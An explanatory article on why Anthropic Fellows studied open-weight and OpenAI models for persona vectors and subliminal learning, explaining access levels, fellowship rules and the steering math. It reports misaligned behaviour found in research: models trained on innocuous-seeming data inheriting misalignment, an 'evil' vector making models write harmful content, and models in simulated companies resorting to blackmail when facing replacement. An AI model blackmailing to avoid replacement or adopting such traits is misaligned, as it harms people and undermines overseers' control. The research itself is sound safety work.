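# Why Anthropic Fellows studied Qwen, Llama and OpenAI models instead of Claude

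## The two experiments and three kinds of access to a model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, runs a Fellows program that gives people outside its staff several months of funding and mentoring for a project on AI safety. Two results from the program became widely known in the summer of 2025. Persona vectors are numerical patterns inside a language model that correspond to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers can use them to strengthen or weaken the trait. Subliminal learning occurs when one model acquires a trait of another by training on data with no evident connection to that trait. The researchers reported these results on other companies' models rather than Claude: Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a Llama model from Meta, and several models from OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic.

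This looks odd to anyone who makes the common assumption that research at a company is on its own systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts external researchers, who often have only a deployed system's answers, with internal teams, who may see the whole model and its training pipeline. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a model's owner examining its own system as the standard example of an investigator with full access. Fellows are not employees, but they are not quite outsiders either.

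### Who did the work, and on which models

Cloud, Le and colleagues announced *Subliminal Learning* on July 22, 2025. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who contributed equally, were Anthropic Fellows. Their co-authors were James Chua and Jan Betley of Truthful AI, Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and Owain Evans of Truthful AI and UC Berkeley. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model (the "teacher") to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format and trained a fresh copy of the same model (the "student") on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal far more often than before. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports a rate of over 60% for a GPT-4.1 model, against 12% for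 controls. Preferences for other animals and for trees also passed to the student, as did misalignment (a tendency toward harmful or malicious answers). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked mathematics instead of numbers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its smaller versions GPT-4.1 mini and nano, GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no such effect on a Qwen2.5 student, and a theorem in the paper likewise assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters.

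Anthropic's *Persona vectors* followed on August 1, 2025. Fellows led this project too; the DeepLearning.AI article *Toward Steering LLM Personality* lists the authors as Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have roughly seven and eight billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal activity while it showed a trait and while it did not, and took the difference as the trait's vector. Their main traits were evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). When they added the "evil" vector to the model's activity, it began to write about unethical acts. They also used the vectors to identify training data likely to make a model's character worse, and to keep a model from acquiring a bad trait during training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used as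 a tool to write the contrasting instructions and a set of 40 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers.

Press reports were inconsistent about who did the research. VentureBeat called the subliminal learning paper "a new study by Anthropic", and the blogger Simon Willison (2025), in his post *Subliminal Learning*, called it a "new alignment paper from Anthropic". IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* named Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI, while The Decoder described a team from the fellows program and other institutions. For persona vectors, VentureBeat credited the fellows program and The Decoder credited Anthropic alone.

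There is some basis for describing this research as "by Anthropic". The subliminal learning announcement is on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and the company's post on persona vectors uses "we" throughout and credits the fellows in a line at the end. But of the subliminal learning paper's eight authors, only Marks was affiliated with Anthropic itself, while two were fellows and five came from elsewhere. Readers who know the work only as "by Anthropic" will naturally assume that the company tested its own product.

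### Parameters, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes these rows through several dozen layers of arithmetic that use the parameters. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the text, while the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. The calculation produces a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

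Training sets a model's parameters. A training program measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts some example text, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples after the main training. It can give a model a new skill or, as in both studies here, a new character trait.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the model contains a table of parameters W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W (in practice, BA is multiplied by a constant). Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d + k) numbers, where r is called the rank, while W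 has dk. For a square table with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this comes to 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16,777,216, or under one percent. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. This reduction in trainable numbers makes it possible to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

All of this requires having the model's parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are open-weight models, meaning that Alibaba and Meta publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Claude and the GPT-4.1 models are closed-weight models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as models that people can reach only through an API or similar means. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's program send requests to the company's servers and receive the results.

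### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight access

How much a researcher can find out depends on which of these things they can access. For example, a model might prefer owls, meaning only that it names the owl unusually often when asked for its favorite animal.

Prompting access means a researcher can only send text to a model and read its replies. The researcher can ask the question a thousand times in different wordings, count how often the model answers "owl", and compare the count with another model's. This measures how often the behavior occurs, but does not reveal whether it comes from the training data, a hidden instruction or the phrasing of the prompt. Prompting can also miss the trait. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range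 of possible inputs, so the outcome depends on how the evaluator asks. For example, in a comment on the forum copy of Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning*, a co-author explained that they had more success bringing out the animal preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they put a line such as "Here are 3 numbers" before the question.

Fine-tuning access lets a researcher have a provider train its model further on the researcher's own data, without seeing the parameters. The researcher uploads a file of examples and gets back a modified model to question. This is enough to run the owl experiment. One student trains on numbers from the owl-loving teacher, another trains on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction, and the difference between the students measures the effect of the teacher's trait. Someone who can only ask a model questions cannot establish this kind of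 causal claim.

The experiment still leaves open what exactly the student learned. A reader who repeated it on GPT-4.1 nano found that the student also answered "owl" about 1% of the time when he asked for its *least* favorite animal, which the original model almost never did. The student also said "owl" more often when he asked for any three-letter word. He could not tell whether the training had instilled a liking for owls or had just made the word more probable. This is a fair concern about the animal result as a whole, but a weaker one for misalignment, because a single word becoming more probable would not explain the student's harmful answers.

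Weight access means having the model's parameters, which lets a researcher read and change its activations and train it by any method. In the owl case, a researcher could look for the direction in the activations that distinguishes owl answers from others, subtract it, and check whether the model loses its liking for owls but can still use the word. A researcher could also study how numbers transmit the liking, which is disputed. Zur, Loftus and colleagues argue that certain tokens become entangled in training, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated token such as "087". *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* argues that this entanglement isn't necessary and traces the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare places in the data where teachers with different biases would have predicted different tokens. Finding these places requires the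 teachers' predictions at every position in the text, which a researcher with the weights can compute.

The literature usually speaks of black-box, grey-box and white-box access instead. The meanings of "black-box" and "white-box" are fairly stable, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data and observing activations as grey-box access, and changing activations as white-box. Under that scheme, extracting a persona vector would count as grey-box access, while using it to alter behavior would count as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* instead defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration without the model's weights, and does not include fine-tuning in the definition. The typical holder is a business that uses another company's model. The plain names avoid this confusion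 but are somewhat coarse. For instance, Charnock and colleagues note that a company can let outsiders work with activations through a special API while keeping the parameters on its own servers, which gives outsiders some of the powers of weight access without the weights.

### Permission, necessity and convenience

The fellows' choice of Qwen, Llama and GPT models may have depended on what the program permitted, what each method required and what was convenient. The program's written terms and whatever individual mentors arranged determined which models the fellows could use. A persona vector is computed from a model's activations, so prompting access to any model, including Claude, would not have been enough. Subliminal learning needed a model that the researchers could prompt as a teacher and then fine-tune as a student, so closed OpenAI models with fine-tuning access were sufficient.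 Small open-weight models are also convenient because they cost little to run, other laboratories can check the results, and code from one project can be reused in the next. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a fellowship project of May 2025, mentored by Jack Lindsey, that used the same Llama and Qwen models as the persona vectors paper. Habit and shared tools may therefore have played a part, but this is an inference, since neither of the two announcements gives a reason for the choice of models.

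People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. A method's need for activations does not show that Claude was off limits, since Anthropic has Claude's weights, or that the method would fail on Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and used the resulting vectors to change the model's behavior. Chen, the first author of the persona vectors paper, is a core contributor, and the paper's only listed affiliation is Anthropic. Their result doesn't explain the choice made in 2025, but it shows that vectors of this sort can also be found in a model without open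 weights.

Anthropic hosting a piece of research implies that the company paid for it, mentored the researchers and thought the work worth publishing under its name. An employee may also have been among the authors, as Marks was. Hosting does not imply that the researchers had access to Claude's parameters. Anthropic can fund and advise researchers without giving them its most closely guarded asset, and Charnock and colleagues name the leak of proprietary information as a main risk of wider access. Hosting also does not show that a finding about Qwen applies to Claude. Claude's absence from the published experiments does not show that anyone had forbidden its use, or that Anthropic's own staff never tried the same experiments on it.

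## What the fellowship's terms allowed and what its projects used

When Anthropic invited applications for the first cohort of fellows, with a deadline of January 20, 2025, it told applicants that all research projects would use "publicly available APIs and open-source models". Strictly, a model is open-source only if its developer has published the software and data behind it as well as its weights. But AI researchers commonly apply the term to open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, and the fellows evidently read it that way.

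The first cohort was a pilot of 10 to 15 people, who were to start in mid-March 2025 and work for six months. Subliminal learning and persona vectors were announced that July and August, and Anthropic planned to bring in its next cohort in October. Both projects therefore almost certainly fell under the original terms.

Anthropic did not employ the fellows. They worked in spaces shared with other AI safety researchers and regularly visited the company's offices in San Francisco or London. Each received a stipend of $2,100 a week and met weekly with Anthropic researchers. The cohort shared a budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data collected from people, and all other research costs. Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce an AI safety paper as first or joint first author.

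### How the wording changed

In an August 2025 job posting, Anthropic told applicants for the October cohort that fellows "will use external infrastructure", and gave open-source models and public APIs as examples. It called the fellowship an "external collaboration program" and said that a third-party company would employ the fellows. By January 2026, Anthropic had changed the wording to "will primarily use external infrastructure". It kept that wording in a March 2026 posting and in an advertisement for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, and the University of Chicago copied it into a summer 2026 listing for its graduate students.

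The original sentence covered every project and listed everything fellows could use. The August version made the list a set of examples but still required anything a fellow used to come from outside Anthropic. "Primarily" removes that requirement and allows exceptions. Anthropic did not explain the change in any of these postings or describe what an exception would look like. It may have already made some exceptions and updated the text to match, or it may have just wanted a less rigid sentence. The looser wording came months after the two studies were finished, so it is not evidence that the fellows of early 2025 could work with Claude's parameters.

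Both versions of the fellowship's terms provide about $60,000 per fellow for computing. The earlier terms offered about $10,000 a month for six months, and the 2026 postings offer about $15,000 a month for four. The 2026 terms are somewhat more generous because they also include funding for other research expenses. The computing budget pays for a great many API requests and for repeated fine-tuning of models with seven or eight billion parameters, the kind of work both studies involved.

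Fellows are also still expected to produce a public result. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. On its program page for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic reports on a larger group, the more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025, and says over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

### What fellows could do with Claude

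Claude has a public API, and nothing in the 2025 sentence excluded it. Anyone can use the Claude models through the API by opening an account, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), a help page about a separate scheme that gives outside safety researchers free API credits. A fellow could therefore send Claude thousands of questions and count the answers, place it in a simulated workplace, or, as the persona vectors team did, use it to write test material.

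The rule excluded everything that only Anthropic's own systems could provide. Fellows could not read Claude's activations or add a vector to them, and they could not train Claude by Anthropic's internal methods. They also had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models or to its pretrained models, the versions that exist before training to behave as assistants. The public had almost no way to fine-tune Claude either. Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and the only option listed on the help page is a preview for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service.

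So the rule concerned how fellows accessed a model, regardless of which company had made it. Fellows could use GPT-4.1 and Claude on the same terms as each company's customers, but OpenAI's customers could also fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models.

The rule therefore explains Claude's absence only if the experiment needed something that Claude's public API did not provide. A project that needed only a model's replies could have used Claude under the rule.

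Fellows could still test Claude in the form customers use, and they were expected to publish what they found, so the rule would have been a poor way to keep critical research away from Anthropic's own product. It did prevent them from looking for the internal causes of Claude's behavior, and an outside critic might reasonably regret that limit.

### Possible reasons for the rule

Anthropic gave no reason for the rule in the first announcement or the later postings. The closest it comes is in explaining why its credits scheme does not give researchers nonpublic models. It says it must balance support for research against "the safety and integrity of our systems" and sustain a free program that sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves nonpublic models for a very limited number of partners who test them before release.

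This is only an analogy, since the volume of applications could hardly be a reason in the case of 10 to 15 fellows whom Anthropic had already selected and matched with mentors. Concern for the safety of Anthropic's systems could apply to both groups. According to the same page, close collaborators of Anthropic employees can use an internal approval process to ask for an exemption from the usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. Fellows seem to fit that description. An exemption would let them send Claude prompts that might otherwise get an account flagged, but it would not give them the model's parameters.

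Security may have been one reason fellows studied other models instead of Claude, though this is an inference. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot take the copy back. Fellows worked outside Anthropic's offices, and the August 2025 posting allowed them to work remotely from anywhere in the United States. It would be reasonable for a company to withhold its parameters from people working this way. The argument is weaker for activations, which a company can share through a special API without releasing the parameters. However, someone would have had to build and supervise that API for a six-month pilot program.

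Confidentiality is a related concern. Someone who works inside a company's training system learns about its data, methods and plans, and many fellows do not stay. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time, and that many others went on to safety work elsewhere. Some of those employers may well be competitors. A secrecy agreement would reduce the risk that fellows disclose confidential material, but not giving them access to it removes that risk.

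The rule also made publication easier, because a paper about Qwen contains no Anthropic secrets for a reviewer to remove. This suits a program that expects a paper from each fellow within a few months. Publishing would not have required a ban on internal models, since Anthropic staff have published research on Claude's activations, but easier publication would have offset some of the ban's drawbacks.

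The fellows' employment status is a less convincing reason. Anthropic also runs a STEM Fellows Program, which brings scientists and engineers to its San Francisco office for three months to evaluate and improve Claude's abilities in their fields. The program promises them "frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling", so Anthropic is willing to give internal tools to people who come for a single summer. This could be because STEM fellows work in person at the company and their task is to make Claude better at science, which would make little sense with another company's model. The posting also does not promise them access to parameters, so they may face a similar limit.

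Security and ease of publication seem the most likely reasons for the rule, because both fit what Anthropic did put in writing about the program, that fellows work outside its offices and produce a public paper at the end. No document ranks the two reasons, and a mentor who helped draft the rule might give a different account.

### What other fellows used

If the rule and the method together explain the choice of models, other fellowship projects should use open-weight models when they need activations, but should be able to use closed models from any company when they need only a model's replies. It would also mean that no fellow in the early cohorts trained Claude on Anthropic's systems.

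The study of agentic misalignment, harmful behavior by a model that acts on its own toward some goal, needed only prompting access. According to Anthropic, fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. In this kind of experiment, the researchers describe a situation in text, the model replies with an action, and a program carries out that action in the simulation. Because every major developer sells prompting access, one team could compare 16 models without seeing any model's parameters.

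Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, released circuit-tracing software that produces attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the internal steps a model took to reach a particular output. A user can change the value of a feature, an internal pattern the software has identified, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This requires access to the model's weights. The release was also meant for the public, so it had to work on models whose weights are public. With access to Claude's weights, the fellows could have mapped Claude, but people outside Anthropic could not have used the software on it.

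*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI model helps them. Judy Hanwen Shen did the work as part of the Fellows Program, and Alex Tamkin is an Anthropic researcher on the program's list of mentors. In the main study, 52 people had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could consult an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster on the tasks on average.

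The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experiment studied people, so the model only had to be a capable programming helper. Claude could have filled that role through its public API, and the program's rule allowed it. The assistant was part of an online interview platform, which may have determined the choice, but this is a guess. A fellow's paper can therefore leave out Claude even when neither the rule nor the method requires a competitor's model.

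### A study that trained Claude

One project from the same period did train Claude. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to fine-tune a model without human labels, for tasks where people cannot reliably judge the answers. If fellows carried out this project, it would be a direct exception to the rule.

Their method has the model label the data itself. Suppose the task is to decide whether each of many solutions to a math problem is correct. The researchers give random labels to a few examples (typically eight) and then add further labels one at a time. They score the whole set D of labeled examples as

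U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. It is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label after seeing all the other labeled examples. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search keeps a new label if it raises the score. It sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, to avoid settling too early on a poor set, but the probability of this shrinks as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

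With Llama models, the method matched training on correct labels on two standard tests and beat training on crowdsourced human labels on a third. Wen and colleagues then tried it at commercial scale. They had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then fine-tuned it on those labels into a reward model, which scores answers. They used the reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, which favors answers with high scores. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier announcement by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a similar run with Claude 3 Haiku as the reward model and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the assistant, using data that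 Anthropic had used to train its released models.

None of this was possible with public APIs, because the team needed pretrained versions of Claude, Anthropic's reinforcement learning systems and its private training data. But there is no good evidence that anyone on the team was a fellow. The paper lists its first author, Jiaxin Wen, under Anthropic and does not mention the Fellows Program. His profile from MATS, a separate training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as a scholar in the summer of 2024, with Ethan Perez of Anthropic among his mentors. It does not mention an Anthropic fellowship either.

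An Anthropic affiliation does not prove that someone was an employee, because Shen gives an Anthropic email address in the paper she wrote through the fellowship. Wen's status is therefore unclear, and his paper cannot count as an exception to the rule. It does show that a team with outside members could publish a study that involved training Claude. Five authors gave other affiliations, including New York University and George Washington University. The paper does not describe who ran which experiment, so Anthropic's staff may have done all the work on Claude.

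Fellows later worked on the same problem in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether such methods hold up under harder conditions, such as when nearly all the training examples belong to one class, or when some other feature of the text stands out more than its truth. No technique did well on all the challenges. The two first authors belonged to both MATS and the Fellows Program, and Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote both this paper and the one on Claude 4 Sonnet. The fellows reused math solutions from the earlier study but ran everything on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Several of their methods read the model's activations, which Claude's public API does not provide.

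| Project | Fellows involved? | Access needed | Models used | Would Claude's public API have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Yes | Weight access | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No |
| Subliminal learning | Yes | Prompting and fine-tuning access | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No |
| Agentic misalignment | Yes | Prompting access | 16 frontier models from several developers | Yes |
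| Circuit tracing | Yes | Weight access | Models that outsiders can open | No |
| Skill formation (Shen and Tamkin) | Yes | Prompting access | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Challenges for unsupervised elicitation (Canavan and colleagues) | Yes | Weight access | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | No |
| Unsupervised elicitation (Wen and colleagues) | Not established | Weight access, including pretrained models | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet | No |

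In the two elicitation studies, people inside Anthropic trained Claude, while fellows working on the same subject used Llama. This contrast is consistent with the written rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule determined the choice of model, because it comes from only one pair of papers and they had different aims. Wen and colleagues wanted to show that their method could train a commercial assistant, so they needed a commercial model. Canavan and colleagues wanted to find where such methods fail, and a Llama model was adequate for that.

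The elicitation team had access to Claude's parameters but still ran its three main benchmarks, and most of its checks on the method, on Llama. It used Claude mainly to find out whether the method would work in commercial training, though one co-author also repeated the early findings on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model to rule out a mistake. This suggests that researchers with full access to Claude may still prefer an open-weight model for developing a method. The persona vectors team might have begun with Qwen and Llama even if Anthropic had had no rule.

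## Persona vectors: why the method needed open weights

The persona vectors team recorded a model's activations to find a vector, changed them to test it, and changed them again while training a model. No public API for Claude or GPT-4.1 lets a customer record or change activations, so fellows who had to use public tools needed a model whose parameters they could download.

### How to compute a persona vector

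The procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. For "evil", the description was behavior that reflects clear, harmful intent toward others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used these to write pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt might tell the model that it is an evil AI, and the other that it is a helpful AI. Claude also wrote neutral questions whose answers could reveal the trait, such as one asking how the model thinks animals should be treated.

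According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, the researchers gave Qwen or Llama each system prompt with a question and collected 10 responses. When asked about animals, a model with the evil prompt might answer that they should suffer and die, while the same model with the helpful prompt would recommend kindness. Up to this point the researchers needed only prompting access, so they could have collected the same kind of responses from Claude.

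The next step requires the activations. As a model processes a response, each layer adds its result to a running row of several thousand numbers for every token, which researchers call the residual stream. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains that the pipeline takes these rows at one layer and averages them over all the tokens of a response. Each response is then a single row of numbers, a. The persona vector v is

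v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ a⁺ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ a⁻

S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, S⁻ is the set that do not, and |S⁺| and |S⁻| are the numbers of responses in each. The vector is the mean activation for responses with the trait minus the mean for responses without it. The researchers can compute one vector for every layer, and they keep the one that has the strongest effect when they steer with it.

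Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. Two evil responses have the average activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two kind responses have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the persona vector is their difference, (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length, written |v|, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If writing in English adds 10 to the first number of every response, the first number of both means also increases by 10, and the difference is still (3, 4).

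The method needs both evil and non-evil responses because an average over evil responses alone would mix the trait with the language, topic and sentence structure. Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets have in common, but leaves any other differences between them. If the evil responses were also shorter, for example, the vector would partly represent shortness, so the researchers still had to check that it controlled the trait.

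A prompting API returns the model's text but not the activations that produced it. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but many different activations in the middle layers could lead to the same probabilities, so a customer cannot calculate the persona vector from them.

### Monitoring and steering a model

Once researchers have a vector v, they can measure how far any activation a points in its direction by calculating the projection, a · v / |v|, where a · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the example, the evil mean has a projection of (5×3 + 6×4)/5 = 7.8 and the kind mean has one of (2×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.8. A new prompt that produces the activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, two-fifths of the way from kind to evil.

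For monitoring, the researchers take this measurement at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Anthropic reported a test with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The stronger the projection, the more the response tended to show the trait, so the researchers could use it to predict the model's behavior. A slow change over a long, ordinary conversation would probably be harder to detect than the effect of an explicit instruction to be evil.

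To monitor a trait, a researcher must read the model's activations but doesn't need to change them. Someone with only prompting access can have another model score each finished reply, as the team did with GPT-4.1-mini. These scores also measure the trait, but they can't provide a warning before the reply is written or show where in the model the trait is represented.

Steering requires changing the activations. At every token, the researchers replace the activation h at the chosen layer with

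h + αv

where α is a number they choose. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. With α = 1, the activation (4, 3) becomes (7, 7), and its projection increases from 4.8 to 9.8. With α = −0.4, it becomes (2.8, 1.4), and its projection falls to 2.8, the same as that of the kind mean. Lambert describes how the text changes as α increases for the "evil" vector. At 0.5 the model is still mostly helpful but its advice is slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme and harmful content with apparent enthusiasm.

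Steering tests whether the vector causes evil responses, which the subtraction could not show. If the vector were only correlated with evil responses, adding it to a model with no evil instruction would not make the model write them. The team did the same with sycophancy and hallucination, and also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

On a downloaded model, steering takes a few lines of code. The usual tool is a forward hook, a function that runs after a layer finishes its calculation and can change the result before it reaches the next layer. Customers who can only prompt a model through an API can't insert such a function. They can write "be evil" in the prompt, which also changes the activations, but it changes many things at once and so can't test whether one particular direction controls the trait.

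### Steering after training and during training

The team also wanted to repair or prevent bad traits that a model acquires during fine-tuning. They were following up on emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They built datasets that have this effect, including one with wrong answers to math questions. Models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

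Their first remedy was to subtract the persona vector after training, whenever the model generated text. This reversed the change in character but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Some loss of ability is unsurprising, because the subtraction affects every token the model writes, including tokens unrelated to the trait.

The second remedy, preventative steering, is to *add* the bad vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward. The two-number example shows why this can work. Suppose a question produces the activation (2, 2), and the model would predict the bad training answers best from (5, 6). Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until the model produces something close to (5, 6) by itself. If the researchers add (3, 4) at that layer, the activation is already (5, 6), and training has no error to correct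 in that direction. When they stop adding the vector, the activation goes back to (2, 2). Training can still change the parameters in other ways, so the model can learn whatever else is in the data.

Anthropic compared this to a vaccine and reported that it kept the models' behavior good with little or no loss on MMLU. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), from the fellowship, gives figures for a related problem. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to increase hallucination even though the facts were meant to be true. The model would not have stated either a new fact or an invented one before this training, so learning new facts may also teach it to state things it does not know.

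| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | About 6% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | None | 93% |
| Vector subtracted after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Both kinds of steering in the table brought hallucination back to its level before training. Subtracting the vector after training made the model lose more than half of what it had learned and lowered its MMLU score. Preventative steering left the MMLU score intact, but accuracy on the new facts was still 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The announcement's claim of "little or no loss" therefore holds for general knowledge as measured by MMLU, but less well for the new facts the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, where there was no bad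 trait to prevent, and found a negligible effect on MMLU.

An independent test supported the MMLU result but found a weaker effect on the traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used the same two models and added the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. As they increased the steering strength for a given trait and model, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning had raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. Even the strongest preventative steering reduced hallucination only to 77.3% on the smaller Qwen model and 94.6% on Llama, though sycophancy fell further, to 59.8% and 27.9%.

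One possible reason for the difference is that Chen and Arditi added the vector at every layer, while Tang and colleagues added it at only one. The two teams also trained on different data, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

Tang and colleagues found a side effect that MMLU does not measure. They tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted how often the models complied. With the hallucination vector, compliance on the smaller Qwen model fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. With the sycophancy vector, compliance on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller change could be due to chance. The larger change is a good reason to doubt that a model with a stable MMLU score is otherwise unchanged.

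Preventative steering needs more control over a model than any other use of persona vectors, because the researcher has to change activations thousands of times during training. An ordinary fine-tuning API does not allow this. The provider runs the training, so even a customer who had the right vector could not apply it. The customer could add an instruction to be evil to every training example and leave it out after training, which relies on similar reasoning, but that would test instructions rather than persona vectors.

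### Finding harmful training data

Persona vectors can also help predict, before any training, whether a dataset will make a model's character worse. The researchers take each question in the dataset and have the model write its own answer. They then run both the model's answer and the dataset's answer through the model, record the activations, and calculate

projection difference = (a_data − a_own) · v / |v|

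where a_data is the average activation for the dataset's answer and a_own is the average for the model's own. If the dataset's answer has the activation (4, 5) and the model's own answer has (3, 2), the difference is (1, 3) and the score is (1×3 + 3×4)/5 = 3. A positive score means that the dataset's answer is further in the evil direction than what the model would have written, so training on it should push the model that way. Comparing the two answers matters because some questions produce a high projection whatever the answer is. An answer identical to the model's own gets a score of zero.

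*Toward Steering LLM Personality* reports a test of this on eight fine-tuning datasets, in which models trained on higher-scoring datasets showed more of the trait. The researchers then scored samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and language models, and fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and random samples. The samples that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, and the lowest-scoring samples generally had the opposite effect.

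A simpler approach would be to have another language model read the conversations and remove the bad ones, and this requires only prompting access. But Anthropic reported that the scores still predicted the result after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples did not look harmful to people either. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination, perhaps because the model had to guess what the user meant. This is good evidence that activations contain information a reader of the text can miss.

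A researcher who screens data this way must read the model's activations for every answer in the dataset and for a second set of answers, which the model has to generate first. A fine-tuning API would be enough to train on the selected samples at the end and check the prediction, but it would not provide the scores used to select them.

### Why the team used small models

These requirements rule out closed models for anyone outside the company that owns them, but they do not explain why the team chose models with only seven or eight billion parameters when open-weight models with 70 billion or more were also available. The best explanation is that the study needed many training runs.

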